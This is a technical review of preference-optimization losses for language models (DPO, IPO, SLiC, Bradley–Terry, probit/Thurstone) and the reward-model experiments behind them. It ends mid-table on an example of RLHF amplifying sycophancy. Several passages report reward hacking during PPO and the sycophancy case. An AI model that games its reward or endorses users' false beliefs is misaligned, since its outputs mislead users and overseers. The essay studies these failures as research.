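Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, loosen the tie to Bradley–Terry much further. Their choice rules allow people to decline to compare two responses that seem too different, but still require some consistency. If people prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid combination of reward formula and loss fits any choice rule of this kind, even if the loss isn't convex. A developer therefore doesn't need to justify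 an algorithm by one particular model of choice. The proof doesn't show which combination works best, and the paper's only experiment is a toy one.

The logistic curve simplifies the formulas in three places. First, the probability of choosing a response becomes its Bradley–Terry strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Second, at β = 1, a response's strength is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. In the example, the strengths are 0.358 for A and 0.973 for B, so the probability of choosing B is 0.973/(0.358 + 0.973) = 0.73. Third, the same strengths go directly into the Plackett–Luce formula, so Rafailov and colleagues can extend DPO to rankings without the integrals that a probit model would need.

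The loss is also still binary cross-entropy, so each pair's gradient keeps a simple weight, which is β times the predicted probability of the choice the person did not make. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. A probit loss also weights each pair's gradient, so this safeguard doesn't depend on the logistic curve.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO gives the same policy as RLHF, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it. This holds even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. The DPO loss of a policy is the Bradley–Terry loss of its implicit scores, so if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, both methods make the same mistake.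 The proof covers only exact minima, which real training seldom reaches, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the equivalence is conditional.

### A family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. Like the work on symmetric losses, they treat reward modeling as classification over pairs, so any classification loss f gives a reward-model loss f(margin). Replacing the margin with βΔ gives a policy loss, f(βΔ). They require f to be convex and to slope downward at zero, so that training begins by widening the gap in favor of the chosen response.

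Three published methods fit this pattern. DPO uses the logistic loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machine classifiers. Azar and colleagues' identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss. Tang and colleagues also list losses that nobody had yet used for this purpose, such as the exponential loss and the Savage loss. The Savage loss isn't convex, because it always decreases but stays between 0 and 1. They don't list the probit loss, but it also fits the pattern.

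The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the gap (positive numbers) or narrow it (negative numbers) at different values of z = βΔ.

| Method | Loss | Push at z = 0 | Push at z = 2 | Push at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DPO with the probit curve | −log Φ(z) | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
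| IPO | (z − 1)² | 2.00 | −2.00 | −6.00 |

The original SLiC differs slightly from the version here. As *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it, the original loss compares the policy's own log probabilities, without a reference policy, and adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred response.

Near the start of training, when the policy is still close to the reference, the smooth losses behave alike. Tang and colleagues show this with a Taylor expansion:

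f(βΔ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βΔ + ½ f″(0) β²Δ²

The middle term moves the policy towards the chosen responses. The last term pulls it back towards the reference policy, and the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| sets the relative strength of that pull. This ratio is 0.5 for DPO and 1 for IPO in the form shown in the table, so DPO with β = 2 starts out much like IPO with β = 1.

This pull is only a stand-in for the KL penalty, because it acts on the pairs in the dataset rather than on the responses the policy itself would write. On a summarization task, Tang and colleagues found that the two quantities moved together when β was large and the policy stayed near the reference, but less closely when β was small.

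They then compared the losses on summarization, first with an 11-billion-parameter model serving as the true judge. They trained policies for 20,000 steps with many values of β and evaluated them every 2,000 steps. As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rate rose and then fell, and every loss reached about the same peak win rate at about the same KL divergence. The squared losses did best with β near 1, and most of the others with β near 10. They then had the language model PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally well once β was tuned, so the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

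### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because, when one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can match the 100% win rate only with an infinite score difference. That difference outweighs any finite penalty, so the losing response gets a probability of zero however large the penalty's weight β is.

More generally, fitting log odds makes gains near certainty very valuable. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its log odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO uses the average win rate against responses from the dataset as the reward, and this lies between 0 and 1. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) accordingly describes IPO as the usual RLHF objective with a different reward. The closed form is the same as in DPO, since the penalty is still the KL divergence. The loss is

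loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

which pulls the log-ratio gap for every pair towards 1/(2β). (Tang and colleagues' version aims for 1/β, a difference that rescaling β removes.) When people disagree, the votes on each side partly cancel. If a share p of them prefers the first of two responses, the average loss is smallest at a gap of (2p − 1)/(2β), which is a straight line in p. For DPO the best gap is log[p/(1 − p)]/β.

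The next table gives the probability that the optimal policy assigns to the more popular of two responses that were equally likely under the reference policy.

| Share of votes | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

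When one response gets 99% of the votes, raising β to 10 still keeps DPO close to the reference model, but when it gets 100%, raising β has no effect. Most preference datasets have a single vote per pair, so the preferred response always has 100% of the votes. Even with three votes per pair, a response that 80% of people prefer wins all three about half the time.

Azar and colleagues tested this on problems with only three possible responses. In their data, the first response beat each of the others once, and the second beat the third once. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always gave the first response, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They also found that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. Such responses are likely to be common, because in a large set of possible responses many appear only once. They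 left tests on language models to future work.

They also suggest why ordinary RLHF suffers less. A reward model fitted to single votes should also have infinite scores, but in practice it underfits, so its scores stay moderate. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

### Does the runaway gap matter in practice?

Unlike a table of three probabilities, a language model shares its weights across pairs, so if it sees many similar pairs with conflicting votes, it can't widen every gap without limit. Similarly, Tang and colleagues expect DPO to be reasonably well behaved because real preferences are almost never unanimous. This argument is weaker if the model trains long enough to memorize individual votes.

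Real training also stops. The DPO push on a pair is βσ(−βΔ), which never reaches zero but soon becomes too small to matter. Kruzhilov supposes that a pair stops having any effect once the push falls below some tolerance t. Solving for the gap at that point gives

Δ = (1/β) log(β/t − 1), for β greater than 2t

When β is below twice the tolerance t, the initial gradient is too small and the policy hardly moves. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6t and then shrinks as β grows. Kruzhilov saw this pattern when training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The policy's KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and it barely changed when β was very small. The estimated tolerance was about 0.0006.

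Above the peak, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, but only loosely. This contradicts the strong claim that β has no effect. With that tolerance and β = 0.1, the formula allows the gap to grow to about 51, while IPO's target would be 5. The tolerance depends on the learning rate and the optimizer, so these numbers would change between projects. Kruzhilov shows that β directly affects the size of the updates in the same way for the probit curve.

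A developer can also cap the gap without giving up the logistic curve. Conservative DPO, a variant from 2023, assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ)

The loss with softened votes is smallest when βΔ equals log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 2.2 if ε is 10%. The 10% error term from 2017 wouldn't have the same effect, because that loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap widens. The unlimited growth in the gap therefore comes from treating each vote as certain, and softening the votes prevents it just as effectively as changing the curve does.

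According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities near its value under the reference policy but doesn't keep the policy itself near the reference. If training made both responses a hundred times less likely, Δ and the loss would not change. DPO and SLiC share this flaw. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and found that even the chosen responses became less likely than under the reference policy, although they stayed ahead of the rejected ones. Probability then moves to responses outside the dataset that nobody has judged. They kept the Bradley–Terry loss and added a squared penalty that pulls the log ratio of each response, rather than the gap between them, towards a fixed target, and results improved on several reasoning tests.

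A fixed target can also be too small. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 20 times likelier than the chosen one, IPO at β = 1 aims to shift the log ratio by only 0.5, so a policy with zero loss would still make the rejected response about 12 times likelier. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the general condition for this. Keeping the reference policy's ranking is a failure if the goal is for the policy to rank responses as people do, but the KL penalty exists to stop training from overturning the reference policy on weak evidence.

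### Logistic and other losses on language models

The best result for IPO comes from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which trained a summarizer with 770 million parameters on pairs of summaries it generated during training. A larger model predicted which summary people would prefer. Each method was tuned separately, and PaLM 2 compared the summaries. It chose IPO's over DPO's 61% of the time and over SLiC's equally often, while DPO and SLiC were about equal. When β was small, IPO and DPO behaved very similarly.

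This doesn't confirm the argument about unanimous votes. The preference model supplied a probability for each pair, such as 0.8, and the team weighted the two possible outcomes accordingly, so DPO's best gap was finite unless the model was completely certain. IPO may have done better because of how it treats strong preferences short of certainty, or for some other reason. The comparison also covers only one task and one small model.

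In 2025, Wu and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a hinge in a method called RePO. They started from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log probability per token. SimPO keeps the logistic curve, and its results improved as they raised β from 1 to 10, which makes the curve sharper. As β grows very large, SimPO's gradient weight becomes a switch that is on below a chosen margin and off above it. RePO uses this switch from the start, so it has one setting to tune instead of two.

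On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, RePO reached a win rate of 51.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 66.6% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, comparable to SimPO with a large β. At any time, about half the pairs had no effect on RePO's updates, and this share rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400, so pairs that the model already separates well seem to contribute little. Wu and colleagues also report that RePO matched or beat DPO, but RePO has no reference policy, so the two methods differ in more than the shape of the loss curve.

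Viano and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the loss curve more cleanly. They had ratings as well as choices, and they subtracted the scaled rating gap from βΔ before applying either the logistic or the squared loss. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared each with its starting point on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. The logistic version had the best average win rate of all the methods tested and varied least between models. The squared version did well in some experiments but was worse on average.

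Neither curve has a consistent advantage in these studies. The differences between losses are no larger or more consistent than those expected from changing β, the data or the way the pairs are generated, and a language model did most of the judging. One can clearly drop the logistic curve without harm, but there is little evidence that doing so would help.

### How DPO entrenched the model

Rafailov and colleagues presented the Bradley–Terry model as a popular choice and noted that Plackett–Luce would also work. DPO's success made the Bradley–Terry model seem more fundamental than that. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models, and most models called aligned had only had supervised fine-tuning. It took until about the fall to find the right data and settings. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and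 Tülu 2 then set off a wave of research that ran through 2024.

Many researchers who joined that wave learned preference training from the DPO derivation, and later papers tend to follow its order, giving the Bradley–Terry formula before the loss. Wu and colleagues include the formula in their background section, although their own loss doesn't use it. In Kruzhilov's table of DPO and related methods, eight of the 11 take the logarithm of a logistic function.

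Zhou and colleagues write that Bradley–Terry was becoming a "straitjacket" for algorithm design, with some researchers staying close to it and others giving up any connection to a model of human choice. The Bradley–Terry label is also applied to methods that don't need the model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* classes GRPO as a Bradley–Terry method, although GRPO can train on rewards that don't come from comparisons.

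## Would a probit or another curve give a different reward model?

DPO and ordinary reward models can use either the probit or the logistic curve. Whether switching would change the scores, or the policy trained on them, depends on how differently the two curves turn the same votes into scores and on how the developer uses those scores.

### Thurstone's model

In 1927 Thurstone proposed that an item doesn't make the same impression every time someone judges it. The impressions vary around an average according to a normal curve, and people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions of A have mean r_A and standard deviation s_A, those of B have mean r_B and standard deviation s_B, and ρ is the correlation between the two, then

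P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B))

This general version can describe choices that Bradley–Terry can't. Suppose the scores for the sea poem, its corrected copy and the dog poem all have a standard deviation of 1. A reader feels nearly the same about both sea poems, so let their scores have a correlation of 0.95, and let the dog poem's score be uncorrelated with either. If the correction adds 0.52 points, 95% of people prefer the corrected poem to the original, but only 64% prefer it to the dog poem. Bradley–Terry would require 95% in both cases.

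A model can also fit more patterns of preference if each response has its own standard deviation. Suppose A is a provocative joke with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, while B and C are safe jokes with means 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. Then A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. With one score per joke and a fixed curve, A would have to beat C more often than B does, because A has the higher score.

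Machine-learning papers often use a much simpler version, which Thurstone called Case V. It gives every item the same standard deviation and every pair the same correlation, so the denominator is a constant and can be set to 1. The probability of preferring A to B is then Φ(r_A − r_B), the plain probit model.

The extra flexibility leaves the scale of the scores undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine both means and standard deviations, because multiplying all of them by 10 leaves every choice probability the same. The same KL penalty could therefore be strong or weak depending on an arbitrary scale.

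Their remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response, recording whether its quality clears a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears them 69% and 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

### How far apart the curves are

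The table shows the score difference that each curve assigns to a choice probability.

| Choice probability | Logistic | Probit | Ratio | Probit × 1.596 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 2.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 | 3.71 |

The logistic and probit curves would give the same scores in different units if the ratio of the logistic score difference to the probit one were the same at every preference probability. The ratio is nearly constant up to a probability of about 0.73 and then grows, reaching 2.2 at 0.999, because the normal curve has thinner tails. A large score difference makes an upset much rarer under the probit model, so a given share of upsets implies a smaller difference.

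The curves are even closer in the probabilities they predict. Multiplying the probit scores by 1.70 instead of 1.596 keeps the two predictions within one percentage point of each other at every score difference.

Statisticians have known for decades that ordinary data rarely distinguish logistic from probit curves. For example, suppose A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time. If we convert each win rate to a score difference and add the two, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time, and the probit curve predicts 89.1%. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level would require about 16,000 votes on each of the three pairs.

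Fewer votes are needed to tell the curves apart on lopsided pairs. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time and a probit predicts 99.5%. About 2,300 votes per pair would be enough to detect that difference. But careless answers also shift the vote share most on lopsided pairs. If 2% of answers are random, A's share of the votes against C falls by about one point, more than the 0.7 points between the curves.

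Most pairs in preference datasets have only one vote, far fewer than these numbers, and even Chatbot Arena has only about 200 votes for each possible pairing of its chatbots. Pooling all the pairings might distinguish the curves, but a poor fit for other reasons, such as chatbots' strength varying by topic, could easily hide a one-point difference.

The score estimates are also least reliable where the curves disagree most. In Sun and colleagues' error bound for Bradley–Terry reward models, the error in a score difference is the error in the choice probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is close to the true probability. That factor is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0099 at 99%, so the same error in the probability can produce an error in the score difference about 25 times as large at 99%.

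The logistic and normal curves also belong to a larger family. Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, imagines two competitors who score points at random, each at their own rate. The first to reach r points wins. With r = 1, a competitor's chance of winning is their rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. As r grows, the time needed to score r points becomes approximately normal and the model approaches Thurstone's. In the example with two 73.1% results, a race to two points predicts that A beats C 88.6% of the time, between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone predictions.

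Some models of choice can't be told apart with any number of pairwise votes. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) builds on earlier work that established when two such models are equivalent. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution flipped left to right, the difference between two noises is still logistic, so every pairwise probability matches Bradley–Terry. The flipped and ordinary versions differ only when people choose among more than two options. With strengths of 3, 1 and 1, people pick the first option 60% of the time under ordinary Gumbel noise and 64% of the time under the flipped version. Even a perfect fit to pairwise votes would therefore not confirm the ordinary Gumbel noise usually assumed with the loss.

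All of this applies when each pair has many votes. With only one vote per pair, the losses can still lead to different reward models, because a probit loss reacts more strongly to a wrong label on an obvious pair.

### Does only the order of the scores matter?

Sun and colleagues make a more radical argument against relying on any particular curve. They write that a reward model serves to find good responses, so it only has to put responses in the right order, a goal they call order consistency. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would do this equally well.

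They make a weak assumption about annotators, that the chance of a correct label rises from one half towards certainty as the true difference between two responses grows. They don't specify the shape of the curve, so it can be logistic or probit. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a model that agrees with as many votes as possible must score A higher, whichever curve produced the 60%.

Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on how well a model that agrees with noisy labels recovers the true order. The bound applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the labels, and a confident guarantee requires a considerably higher match rate. InstructGPT's reward model matched about 72% of its labelers' choices, so the theorem gives little assurance about ordinary human data. The simpler argument about majorities still holds if there are many votes and the network is flexible enough to fit them.

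The alternative they propose drops the pairs. Each response gets the label "won" or "lost", and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the response alone. The classifier's raw output s serves as the reward, and the loss for a pair becomes

loss = log(1 + e^(−s_chosen)) + log(1 + e^(s_rejected))

The Bradley–Terry loss has one term, which depends on s_chosen − s_rejected. With a loss that gives each score its own term, a developer can use any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees.

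The classifier estimates how often a response would beat a randomly chosen rival, and its score is the log-odds of winning. If the rivals' Bradley–Terry scores are 0 or 2, equally often, a response that scores 1 beats them half the time on average, so its classifier score is 0. A response that scores 3 beats them 84% of the time, so its classifier score is 1.67. The classifier keeps the order but shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.67. The order is reliable only among responses compared with similar rivals, since a mediocre response with weak rivals can win more often than a good one with strong rivals.

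The 12,000 runs used six versions of three language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Sun and colleagues also varied the number of labels, the label noise and how they sampled responses, and used five random seeds. They built the reward models as small networks or decision trees on top of fixed text features, and used an existing reward model as the annotator. To test a trained reward model, they generated 500 responses to each prompt with a language model, kept the response that the trained model scored highest, and scored it with the annotator model.

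The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, including at every number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. Their performance also fell less as the label error rate rose from 5% to 38%, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated annotator's errors followed a logistic curve, so the Bradley–Terry model described its choices correctly, yet it still lost in most settings. The right curve is evidently not enough to get the best reward model from limited, noisy data. But the experiments did not include a probit loss, and they can't show whether people's choices follow another curve.

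Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which improved the results, especially when the responses to a single prompt were alike. Larger differences are easier to label correctly. The result depends on an annotator that can rate a joke and a piece of tax advice on one scale. A reward model always scores both, but people may not be able to compare them.

### Why the sizes matter for a trained policy

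Picking the best of 500 responses uses only their order, so order consistency is enough in this setting. Sun and colleagues claim only that it is enough for sampling-based optimization and contextual bandits (one-step decision problems). They avoided PPO because each of the 12,000 setups would have needed its own fine-tuned language model.

A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For the three responses in the DPO derivation, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a penalty of β = 1, changing the scores can change the policy even if their order stays the same.

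| Scores of A, B and C | Optimal policy's probabilities | Chance that the best of four samples is C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 59% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0.04, 0.07, 0.89 | 59% |
| 0, 1, 1.2 | 0.25, 0.41, 0.34 | 59% |

With the last set of scores, the policy gives B most often, although C still has the highest score. The extra 0.2 points for C don't make up for its lower reference probability.

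Adjusting a single β can undo a change in the reward's unit but not a change in its shape, which stretches some reward gaps more than others. GRPO's standardizing step also removes only shifts and changes of unit.

The probit curve differs mildly in shape from the logistic. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, β is 1, and the probit scores are multiplied by 1.596 so that the curves agree on nearly even pairs. If 73% of people prefer one response, both reward models produce a policy that gives the other response about 27% of the time. If 90% prefer it, the policy gives the other response 10% of the time with the logistic curve and 11.5% with the probit. At 99%, the figures are 1.0% and 2.4%.

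On lopsided pairs, the probit curve would make the policy favor the preferred response slightly less strongly. The policy would give a harmful response that almost everyone rejects 2.4% of the time under the probit, compared with 1.0% under the logistic curve, which is a meaningful difference. A weaker penalty increases the relative difference. With β at 0.5, the policy would give that response about six times in 10,000 under the probit and once in 10,000 under the logistic curve.

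### Ratings and graded comparisons

Most published comparisons test Bradley–Terry against losses that use more information than which of two responses an annotator preferred. The most careful comparison with ratings is *HelpSteer2-Preference*, from NVIDIA. Earlier comparisons used different data for each loss. In this study, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and also compared the two responses, so the researchers could train on both kinds of judgment of the same text.

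The ratings and the comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the rating gap and the strength of preference. But the comparisons also showed small differences that the five-point scale missed. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

The team trained reward models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 6,766 pairs. The regression model predicts the helpfulness rating by least squares and uses no choice curve. The team also trained two variants of Bradley–Terry that use the strength of each preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3. The margin version subtracts m from the score difference inside the logistic function, and the scaled version multiplies the loss by m. The table gives the scores on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks.

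| Loss | Trained from Llama 3.1 | Trained from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression beat plain Bradley–Terry by 1.5 points overall, and scaled Bradley–Terry nearly closed the gap. Combining the two kinds of training did best, and a further adjustment to the weights raised the top score to 94.1. Plain Bradley–Terry still beat regression on reasoning (97.9 against 95.8), while regression was better at telling a good chat response from a great one (84.2 against 80.3).

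A model that gets about 92% of 2,985 tasks right has a sampling error of at least half a point, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The team had also dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or showed no overall preference. This improves the training data but removes many of the close calls that a choice curve is meant to describe.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) helps explain why the Bradley–Terry loss and squared error on ratings end up so close. If every score is nearly right, the difference between two scores is nearly right too, and so is the predicted choice. A small squared error on ratings therefore limits the Bradley–Terry loss. The argument assumes that ratings measure the same quantity as the scores, in the same units, which is only roughly true of ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

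In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that the margin and scaled losses don't come from any model of how people grade a preference. For example, with equal scores and m = 3, the margin loss gives each response a 5% chance of being the much better one, even though the two chances should add up to 100% when the label is "much better".

Their replacement is ordinal regression, which learns thresholds that divide the score difference into grades. If the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2 and the score difference is 1, the probability of "much better" is σ(1 − 2), or 27%. The other grades follow by subtraction, giving 46% for "slightly better", 22% for "slightly worse" and 5% for "much worse". The first two add up to 73%, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so the model extends Bradley–Terry and remains consistent with it.

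Afsharrad and colleagues mention the ordered probit as an alternative, but the ordinal regression loss they derive uses the logistic curve. In their experiments, ordinal regression matched or beat the margin, scaled and soft-label versions of Bradley–Terry, and its prediction was within one grade of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

### Distributions in place of scores

Other reward models output a whole distribution of scores for each response. The one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) asks a language model for a rating and reads off the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9. The chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from its rival's:

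P(chosen preferred) = Σ p_chosen(s) × [sum of p_rejected(t) over all ratings t below s]

Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices, and the average rating is then used as the reward. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which ratings are continuous and follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape.

The average rating and the choice probability can favor different responses. Suppose one response gets a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4, while another always gets a 5. The model predicts that 60% of people prefer the first response, but that response's average rating is 4, so a policy trained on the averages would favor the second. That could be sensible if low ratings reflect serious faults, but the reward would no longer follow the majority.

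When the researchers used the Bradley–Terry loss with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, results fell by 1.1% to 2.1% on all their benchmarks. A second experiment, on role-playing conversations with a 7-billion-parameter model, was less favorable to the new loss, because adding a margin to Bradley–Terry closed nearly all of the gap. The new loss scored 64.3 overall, plain Bradley–Terry 63.5 and Bradley–Terry with a margin 64.2. With more varied training data, the three scores were 68.1, 66.3 and 67.9.

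Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, keep the Bradley–Terry reward model and correct its scores afterwards. They add a small network that learns which scores are plausible for which responses. They train it on the original model's scores, after discarding the roughly 25% of pairs that the model ranked the wrong way round. To score a new response, their method starts from the original score and moves step by step towards the most plausible value. If the original score is outside the range −2 to 2, the method starts from a random point within that range.

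The correction raised the share of harmlessness pairs ranked correctly from 52.1% to 58.1% on one benchmark. On RewardBench the average rose from 55.1% to 56.2%, although the chat score fell from 81.0% to 78.2%. The original model had only 44 million parameters and was barely better than guessing on the harmlessness pairs, so these results are weak evidence of how the correction would affect strong reward models.

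Their policy training is more informative because it depends on the sizes of the scores. Over 3,000 steps of PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty, the corrected scores led to better policies, as judged by a larger reward model. They also delayed reward hacking, in which the policy's scores keep rising while its responses get worse. The advantage shrank under the strongest penalty. The correction may help because it limits extreme scores. But it starts from Bradley–Terry scores, so the experiment doesn't test an alternative to the logistic curve.

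### Tests of the probit loss

Few studies have directly tested a probit loss on language-model reward models. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) presents the Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and Plackett–Luce models in one framework but applies them to optimization problems, not text. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids choosing a curve by treating it as unknown.

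In the most direct test, Fang and colleagues trained a reward model with Thurstone's formula and a separate standard deviation for each response. They compared it with two Bradley–Terry models on data in which several people had judged each pair. One Bradley–Terry model learned from the share of votes for each response, and the other learned only from the majority's choice. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama ranked correctly on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a set of human preferences.

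| Training data | Test | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority choice | Probit with separate deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 |

The probit model ranked between the two Bradley–Terry models or level with the lower one. Switching between vote shares and majority labels changed the results more than switching models did. Fang and colleagues note that Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley thesis also found the two kinds of model comparable.

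The three reward models did about equally well at picking the best of several responses. But when a 1-billion-parameter policy was trained against them with PPO, the probit model and the majority-label Bradley–Terry model soon led to reward hacking, and the policy got worse. This fits the argument about order and size, since reward models that rank responses equally well can still produce very different policies.

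The choice of curve probably didn't cause the failures, since one of the two models that failed used the logistic curve. The majority-label model produced larger margins than the one trained on vote shares, which would have weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward. The probit model's scores had no fixed unit, so they could also have been too large for the penalty, though Fang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

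The probit model with the two threshold labels stayed stable during PPO, and its best version reached 83.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer3. Those labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the improvement reflects extra information as well as a better model.

Fang and colleagues also tried penalizing uncertainty by scoring each response at a low percentile of its reward distribution instead of at its mean, which selected better responses. In the three-joke example, the 10th percentile is −1.8 for the provocative joke and 0.4 for the first safe one, so the safe joke gets the higher score. A model that gives each response a single number can't make this adjustment, whichever curve it uses.

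This test changed the curve and freed the standard deviations at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of the curve. A clean test would train the same network on the same votes with the plain probit loss, match the scale of the two sets of scores, and train a policy on each. Based on the calculations above, the difference would probably be small on close pairs and modest on lopsided ones.

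## What does the loss learn when people's choices do not fit the model?

The logistic and probit models both give each response a single score and assume that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. This shared assumption matters more than which of the two curves is used. If people's choices break it, the model is misspecified, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices. Training still produces a reward model, so it matters what its scores mean in that case.

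### Adding up log odds

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log odds are score differences, so the score of a middle response cancels:

log odds(A over C) = log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C)

Scores that fit every choice probability exist if, for any three responses A, B and C, the log odds of choosing A over C equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. One response can then have a score of 0, and every other response's score is its log odds against that one. The condition is demanding because ten responses have 45 choice probabilities, and the model has only nine independent score differences to match them. Two responses always meet it, so most datasets, which have one pair per prompt, can't show a violation directly.

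Preferences can have a consistent order and still not fit the model. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 61% prefer A to C, every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, but the model requires 69% for the last pair. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo scores fail to capture the order even in some simple games that have one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct a worse case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs, even false ones. In their example, the prompt contains a false belief, responses a and b agree with it, and c and d correct it. The starting model writes a 10% of the time, b 50%, c 30% and d 10%, and the pairs for comparison come from its output.

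| Pair | Share of comparisons | People who choose the first | Log odds | Prediction after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 16% | 49.1% | −0.04 | 43% |
| a, c | 9% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 40% |
| a, d | 3% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50% |
| b, c | 47% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47% |
| b, d | 16% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 58% |
| c, d | 9% | 5.6% | −2.82 | 60% |

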